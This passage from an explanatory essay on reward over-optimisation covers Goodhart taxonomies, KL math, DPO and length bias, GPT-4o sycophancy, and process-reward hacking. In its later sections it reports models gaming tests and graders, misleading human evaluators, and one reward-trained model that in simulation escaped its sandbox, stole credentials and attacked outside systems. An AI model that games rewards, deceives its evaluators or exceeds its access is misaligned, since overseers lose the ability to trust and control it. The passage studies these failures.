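| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range where the proxy was accurate | Longer answers were better in the training data, but the policy's are ten times as long |
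| Causal | The proxy measures something that accompanies quality without causing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
| Adversarial | The policy deliberately manipulates the proxy | The policy works out how the reward model judges length and exploits it |

*Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of rational agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to handle, because statistical methods can correct for expected noise. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate, because typical outputs give no sign of it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal errors. They thought their policies were too weak to show the adversarial form, and warned that their formulas might fail for models capable of it.

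A small invented example produces the whole curve. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are ordinary, with a gold reward of 0, and 9.9% are good, with a gold reward of 1. The proxy scores all of these correctly. The remaining 0.1% are padded answers that deserve −1, but the proxy gives them 2. The proxy is therefore right about 99.9% of the answers. The formula for the optimal policy gives the following results as the KL penalty's weight β is reduced:

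| β | KL | Good answers | Padded answers | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 43% | 3% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 1.20 | 59% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 2.00 | −0.99 |

At first the policy mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones, but once few ordinary answers remain, it starts replacing good answers with padded ones. The proxy overrates a padded answer by 3 points, which multiplies its relative odds by exp(3/β). That factor is about 400 at β = 0.5 and about 10¹³ at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

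The example depends on the largest errors falling on bad answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are instead independent of quality and very large ones are sufficiently rare, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit.

They also prove that the penalty offers no such guarantee when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the probability of an error above t is t⁻³, so that an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that made such errors once in a thousand answers would raise its average score by more than 1 point while moving only about 0.013 nats from the reference model. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would take about 500 nats.

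Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in two open reward models, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. They therefore think the decline Gao and colleagues measured came from errors that depend on an answer's quality, as in the padded-answer example. However, they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the effect of over-optimisation. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that depend on the goal.

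*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that under best-of-n the true reward changes direction at most once as n increases. The paper states this for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy score is between the 50th and 75th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is then 0.25 for one answer, 0.31 for the best of 2, 0.02 for the best of 20 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. It is reasonable to expect only one change of direction when true quality rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, but a developer can't assume this for every reward model.

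### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of these answers is relevant to any one prompt. They prove that

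gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, a standard inequality for KL divergence limits it to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and setting t to √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM random draws, which exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

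A developer with a large dataset and a large budget of comparisons can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely. The developer then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer.

The practical rule is to set K to about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. If p were 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons would support a budget of about 8.0 nats. Ten times as many would support 10.3 nats and raise the limit on the gain by only about 13%. Since p is an idealised quantity that developers can't readily measure, the rule is more useful for deciding how the budget should grow with the amount of data than for choosing its initial value.

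The theory explains how high the gold reward peaks but not why it then falls. In the proof, the proxy score of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has judged gets an average score. A real reward model may give such an answer a very high score, and errors of this kind make the gold reward decline.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to judge up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, then found each proxy's highest gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were reversed at random.

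Log M fitted almost as well as √(log M). For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for √(log M), 80% for √M and 57% for M. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies using best-of-n and policy tilting, which reweights a fixed set of sampled answers according to the formula for π\*. They did not train any policies against the proxies. PPO moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a budget of log(pM) nats may be far too small for it.

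### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They ran each method with seven settings of β and used GPT-4 to judge the summaries against human-written ones.

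As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL constraints, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well, so these results don't favour one formula over the other.

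The cause may be that the DPO loss doesn't determine how much probability unjudged answers receive. Suppose there are three possible answers, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons of them, one favouring each. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the unjudged third answer 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can move probability to unjudged text without increasing the loss. In a small simulated task, all three methods did this.

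Larger models were less prone to over-optimisation in these experiments, and the largest model showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly mattered, but they kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model too.

### The gold model is not a person

All of these experiments used a model as the judge. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, because a real reward model can mispredict the judges' choices, and those choices can also differ from what people actually want. A gold model lets researchers measure only the first problem. To illustrate the second, Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback merely to look as if it were grasping a ball.

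The gold model also gets the riddle about holes and water wrong. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge. The gold curve therefore records an improvement on that prompt, although most people would consider the answer wrong. The experiment may understate the decline that human judges would notice.

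The proxies and the gold model in that study also came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared some errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they were. This is less of a concern in the later experiments. Aouad and colleagues used gold and proxy models from different families, and Rafailov and colleagues judged their policies with GPT-4, which had no part in training them. The rise and fall is therefore unlikely to be specific to one gold model, but it could happen at a quite different KL when people are the judges.

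## What has over-optimisation looked like in real language models?

Ordinary training has no gold model to show when answers start getting worse, so developers and researchers usually notice over-optimisation from its symptoms, such as padded answers, flattery or tampering with tests.

The cause of over-optimisation depends on where the reward comes from. A learned reward model can pick up accidental patterns in its training comparisons. A language model acting as a judge can accept an answer for superficial reasons. A program that checks work can contain a loophole that lets wrong work pass. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these as versions of one problem, in which a simple score stands in for a complicated goal. But a developer who finds a loophole in a test can close it, while a biased reward model has no single line of code to correct,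 so evidence about faulty tests applies to learned rewards only by analogy.

### Longer answers

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length. It used 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained on three datasets: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to general questions; Stack, in which users' votes ranked technical answers; and RLCD, in which a language model was instructed to write better and worse replies in conversations.

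The researchers grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. Answers in the same band have similar lengths, so length explains little of any improvement within a band.

| Dataset | Average length before PPO (tokens) | Average length after PPO (tokens) | Gain in reward | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
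| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because PPO left few WebGPT answers as short as the originals, so there was little to compare. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths were much closer and the share rose to 15%, which is still small. The Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so PPO had less room to gain reward by lengthening them.

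Most of the problem came from the reward models. On WebGPT, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, and the model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that the original model had learned little about the answers except their length.

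Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

R = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 78-token answer earns a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer earns 1. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. They preferred the answers of policies trained with the learned reward models 58%, 58% and 63% of the time.

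The judges took no part in training, so their errors are separate from the reward models'. Any length bias they had can't explain the whole result. The longest of eight WebGPT answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 after training on the length formula, yet the judges preferred these longer answers only 48% of the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also made the answers longer, and the judges liked them less. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text.

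They tried several changes to PPO to control length. These often shortened the answers but always reduced the reward, and none worked on all three datasets. The growth in length that Liu and colleagues traced to GRPO's formula is a different problem, because a program scored those answers and the algorithm itself was at fault.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

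The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had helped to keep flattery in check. Users don't see the answers that a policy writes during training, so a learned model presumably predicted their ratings.

An example with invented scores shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward model gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the model of user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.90 to 0.50. If they make up 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking reverses when user ratings exceed 60% of the total, although neither reward model has become less accurate.

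OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the flattery, and it had asked testers to focus on tone and style without specifically mentioning sycophancy. Some testers still felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. Like the new reward, those tests relied on users' short-term reactions, so they probably had the same bias and were unlikely to expose it.

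In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This explanation suggests a badly weighted mixture of rewards, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues the reward stayed fixed and the optimisation went too far. Without published measurements of quality during training, outsiders can't tell how much bad weighting and excessive optimisation each contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy.

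### Answers that mislead people and judges

Many ChatGPT users could see that the model was flattering them, but a wrong answer is harder to notice when training has made it more convincing. To study this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming problems. They then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

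After training, human evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct) rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The trained models defended wrong answers to the reading questions with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests. The researchers could detect this because they knew the correct answers.

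The results on the reading questions are direct evidence about learned rewards. In the programming task, the reward came from a few simple tests, so the fault there was that the tests were incomplete. The researchers did not ask the model to deceive anyone in either task. A gold model trained on the judgments of hurried evaluators can't reveal their mistakes, and more comparisons from the same evaluators would not correct them.

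Language models acting as judges can make much cruder mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a judge saw the correct answer to each problem and had to decide only whether the policy's answer matched it. The policy ended up writing little more than a stock opening, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, and the judge marked these empty answers correct. The researchers noticed because the answers had become so short, and they trained a new judge with empty answers labelled as wrong. The failure came from the judge, not from the use of verifiable rewards, although the problems had checkable answers.

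### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Training on a flawed reward might also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where a policy is rewarded for passing tests and can sometimes make them pass without solving the problem. These rewards are verifiable, and the flaw is in the program that checks the solution.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it further on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real Anthropic coding environments where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. Training on the documents alone had not caused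 this misbehaviour.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and open training code. At most of the KL penalties tested, all four models learned to cheat even when the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them. With a higher KL penalty, one model more often cheated while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem.

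The wider effects were weaker and less consistent than in Anthropic's study. When the models knew the cheats only from documents, the two Olmo models learned to use them and the two gpt-oss models did not. The Olmo models' overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether a model will frame a colleague, where the rate was 65% in one run and only 15% in another.

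Cheating can't explain all of this. The documents alone raised the scores of two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. The smaller Olmo model's score also drifted upwards in a control run where the cheats did not work, although the larger model's score clearly rose more than its control's. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new cheats in unfamiliar environments but did not become broadly misaligned.

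In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later trained a much larger model, of the same class as Claude Opus, on 80 real environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when this would satisfy a grader. Another language model simulated the results of its actions, so the attacks reached no real systems. The model never launched an unauthorised attack before this training.

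The model appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. This suggests that the model had learned to pursue reward by harmful means without becoming malicious in general. The problem was therefore hard to find, because ordinary alignment tests often have no grader from which the model could earn reward.

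### Following the grader or the developer

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves identically to one that tries to satisfy the developers. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and OpenAI published the study in July 2026.

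The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

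| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually sided with the grader in both conditions. The difference between the conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

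The method requires describing two opposing preferences. When the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models sometimes inferred that the other parties shared it, so a change in behaviour could mean that a model was trying to please its users.

They also ran the experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured the gap in log-odds:

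Δ = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader supposedly prefers it and the other party doesn't, and p₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are swapped. On this scale, the gaps in the table above would be about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader more as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

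A further check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on unit tests. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so the models had probably acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

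The o3 evidence comes from checkpoints of a single training run, not from the released model. The tasks were mostly short programming problems, and the documents described a grader for verifiable rewards. In an earlier experiment closer to learned rewards, Marks and colleagues (2025) used invented documents to teach a model what reward models prefer, and the model then behaved accordingly. A policy can therefore act on beliefs about a reward model, but the researchers planted those beliefs, so the experiment isn't evidence that ordinary RLHF produces them.

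### A training run rolled back

Anthropic encountered reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it undid three days of reinforcement learning in February 2026 after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model had apparently picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one.

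The model had also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats, which are common in honest answers but don't make an answer honest. A simple program can't measure honesty, so this reward probably came from a model's judgement. If so, this is the closest parallel in Anthropic's account to a policy that lengthens its answers to get a higher score from a reward model.

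Anthropic changed the environments responsible and resumed training from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits. It could do this because it had found the problem early. A year before, it had not detected Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults including exploitable rewards, broken tasks and incorrect settings. The flagged environments returned to use only after repairs. Some faulty environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

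Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to incidents, disclosed in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. This is plausible because the model in the experiment with 80 hackable environments carried out similar attacks in simulation. That doesn't prove the link, because Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations, and the company says the test set-up also contributed. In September, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

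## Can the critic be exploited as the reward model can?

Like a reward model, a critic is a learned network that makes errors, and its predictions affect the policy's updates. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that value estimates should resist reward hacking even when they are inaccurate, because they act as a baseline, which leaves the expected objective unchanged. This argument is sound when λ is 1 and weaker when λ is lower.

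### An overrated opening

Suppose a policy can begin its answer by confidently announcing a method, and its chance of success is 0.5 with or without the announcement. The critic predicts 0.5 before the announcement and 0.9 after it, and its prediction doesn't return to 0.5 until 100 tokens later.

With λ = 1, the advantage of the token that completes the announcement is the final reward minus 0.5. The critic's estimate of 0.9 for the overrated state doesn't enter this calculation, so the policy gains nothing on average by reaching that state. The estimate is only a baseline in the advantages of the tokens that follow, so it adds noise without changing the expected update.

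The critic also keeps training on the policy's own answers. If the policy uses the announcement more often, the critic trains on more answers that begin with it, half of which fail. If each of these answers moves the prediction 5% of the way towards the observed reward, the average error falls from 0.4 to 0.04 after about 45 answers. The 5% rate is invented, and a real network may learn faster or slower. A frozen reward model that overrated the announcement would overrate it for the whole run. The critic's correction is never quite complete because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its target changes whenever the policy does.

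### Errors that enter the update

When λ is below 1, the token that completes the announcement gets credit for the rise of 0.4 in the critic's prediction. The fall 100 tokens later should cancel this credit, but GAE multiplies the fall by λ¹⁰⁰, so the token keeps an unearned advantage of 0.4 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰). The table compares this with an error that lasts only one token.

| λ | Unearned advantage, error lasts 1 token | Unearned advantage, error lasts 100 tokens |
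|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The update then makes the announcement more common, although the announcement doesn't increase the reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015), which introduced GAE, warns that bias is more harmful than noise. Even with unlimited samples, a biased method can settle on a policy that isn't a local optimum.

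Retraining also corrects the error more slowly if the critic's targets use a low λ. VC-PPO avoids this by training the critic on the final reward.

Policies sometimes follow a critic's errors. ByteDance's team, for example, attributed the shrinking answers in its long-reasoning runs to a bias in the critic. When Qi and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.99, training became unstable until they repaired the critic, but the instability doesn't establish that the policy had learned to produce text the critic overrated.

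A policy that follows a critic's errors earns no extra reward for it, so the measured reward stalls or falls and a developer can see that something is wrong. When a policy exploits the reward model, the measured reward rises, which looks like successful training.

### An accurate critic of a faulty reward

The critic learns to predict the reward model's score, whether or not that score reflects quality. Suppose a reward model adds one point to every flattering answer, and the policy currently flatters in one answer in ten. A perfect critic's prediction includes 0.1 points for flattery at the prompt and a full point once a flattering opening appears. The tokens of that opening then share an advantage of +0.9.

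Retraining the critic can't correct the reward model's errors, because the reward model also scores the new answers and the critic already predicts those scores correctly. A better critic might even speed up over-optimisation, since it helps the policy learn whatever the reward model favours. The claim that critics resist exploitation therefore applies only to the critic's own errors.

### Paying for each step

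Process reward models score the intermediate steps of an answer. Some are trained to judge whether each step is correct, and others to predict the chance of eventual success. The second kind predicts much the same thing as a critic, but developers usually freeze it and use its scores as rewards for the policy.

People can label the steps, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that one widely used dataset needed 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a cheaper method. A model wrote eight continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each continuation has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the step still has a 57% chance of being labelled correct.

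Adding up the scores is unsafe even when the labels are accurate. Suppose each approved step adds 0.1 to the reward and a correct final answer adds 1. A wrong answer with 20 approved steps scores 2.0, while a correct answer with 5 approved steps scores 1.5. The policy can get a higher reward by writing harmless steps than by solving the problem.

Reinforcement learning researchers knew about this problem long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because each circle included some progress and riding away from the goal carried no penalty.

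### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides explain, showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number. Each step then earns an extra reward equal to the change in potential. With no discounting, this is

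F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over an answer with T steps, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_T₊₁) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s_T₊₁) − Φ(s₁)

Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. If every finished answer has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₁), which depends only on the prompt. All answers to that prompt gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

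If the potential in the example is 0.1 times the number of approved steps so far, the wrong answer still gains 0.1 for each of its 20 steps, but it loses 2.0 when it ends and the potential returns to 0, so its total is 0. The correct answer gains 0.5 and then loses it, which leaves its reward of 1. If a programmer forgot to return the potential to 0 at the end, the totals would again be 2.0 for the wrong answer and 1.5 for the correct one.

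Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed not to make a worse policy optimal when the designer has no further knowledge of the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms that learn the values of actions, such shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at the potential, so it gives the learner a head start without changing the goal.

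A critic's value differences have the same form, so the temporal-difference error, rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), is the ordinary reward plus a shaping reward with the critic as the potential. Schulman and colleagues point out that GAE adds up these shaped rewards, multiplying each later one by another factor of λ. With λ = 1 the sum telescopes, so the critic's later predictions cancel out. With a lower λ the later terms are too small to cancel the earlier ones fully, which is why the announcement kept some of its unearned advantage.

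The same network can therefore be safe as a critic and exploitable as a process reward model. If it outputs 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for three successive states, using those outputs as rewards gives the policy a total of 2.1, and more for every extra step. Rewarding the differences between successive outputs gives the policy only 0.2, which it loses if the answer fails.

### Hacked process rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, adding the step scores to a reward of 5 for a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, meaningless steps still scored 0.12 or 0.13 each, so about 40 of them would add as much reward as a correct answer. Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 11.2% after one pass through the data. Training on correctness alone raised it to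 30.6%.

Subtracting the next step's score from each step's score kept the total from growing with the number of steps, and accuracy recovered to 30.7%. This method resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts in the opposite direction and leaves the first step's score in the total. Adding a cap on high scores raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the result with no step scores.

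In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also found that summed scores ruined training, in their case by step 25. Their process reward model gave higher scores to steps that discussed the problem than to attempts at solving it, and the policy learned to discuss without solving. When they scored each answer by its worst step, training stayed stable until about step 270. The policy then began to write irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", which contain no wrong step.

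Rewarding the policy for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking and raised the average score over five tests to 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training with only correct-answer rewards. Nearly all of that difference came from one test, AMC23, where the scores were 82.5% and 60.0%, so the benefit may be smaller than the difference in averages.

Policies have also exploited other ways of combining step scores. Rahman and colleagues included the share of steps judged correct in the reward, and the policy split simple operations into many small steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39. When they divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into one step. In another run, it appended an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The process reward model based its perfect score on that problem instead, while test accuracy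 fell almost to zero.

Their most successful reward model wrote out a check of every step, but only its final verdict counted towards the main reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with this model and strict rules on answer format averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when a program checked its answers during training. A learned reward model that evaluates steps can therefore be useful if the policy cannot gain reward by changing the number of steps.

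Removing the incentive to add steps doesn't remove errors in the scores. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using only a frozen process reward model's score for the last step as the reward. The reward model predicted the chance of success, as a critic does. Its average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy on AIME 2024 never exceeded 4%. With a second reward model, built to detect wrong steps, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step.

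Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy's answers rephrased, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the first model was rewarding. The average score on new problems fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain. The rest of the gain can't be attributed to better reasoning, because accuracy had barely moved. The test was severe because the small policy could solve almost none of the problems, and so had little chance of raising its score by solving more of them.

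The same pattern has appeared in agents. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes training a model to edit video with tools. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished task fell. The model continued to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 eased the problem, but the average score across three types of task was still only 0.568, hardly better than the 0.559 achieved without process rewards.

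### Steering answers with a value model

Developers can also keep a value model after training and use it to choose what the policy writes. Value-guided decoding, used in *Q♯* (described earlier), compares several possible next tokens or passages and favours those with the highest predicted value. The value model is then a fixed target, like a frozen reward model, and no observed reward cancels its errors.

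Suppose eight possible next passages all have a true value of 0.5, and the value model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The passage with the highest prediction will score about 0.64 on average, but its true value is still 0.5. Errors like these only waste effort. The greater danger is unusual text that the model badly overrates. Tiwari and colleagues used gradients to find 100 tokens that, when added to eight flawed solutions, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer's average from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens also raised scores for solutions to a different year's problems. A separate search against a 7-billion-parameter scorer raised its average from 0.29 to at most 0.35. Ordinary decoding would also rarely produce such text, because the policy gives it very little probability.

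Experiments on choosing between finished answers are more encouraging. Cheng and colleagues used their process reward model to pick the best of 1,024 answers to each MATH problem, and accuracy rose from 42.4% for a single answer to 62.6%, compared with 57.4% for taking the most common answer. The reward model was therefore still useful for choosing between another model's ordinary answers, even though a policy had learned to exploit it during training. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that this kind of selection becomes vulnerable when a reward model is accurate only on typical answers.

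Steering an answer passage by passage can move it much further from typical text than choosing among finished answers. Picking the best of 1,000 finished answers moves the output by 5.9 nats. Picking the best of eight next passages moves it by up to 1.2 nats each time, so it could move by 120 nats over 100 choices. The game-playing system AlphaZero also used a value network to guide its search, but its training included the results of games played with that search, which corrected the network's errors. A value model that stays frozen while it steers a chatbot isn't corrected in this way.

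## Which remedies for over-optimisation work, and how well?

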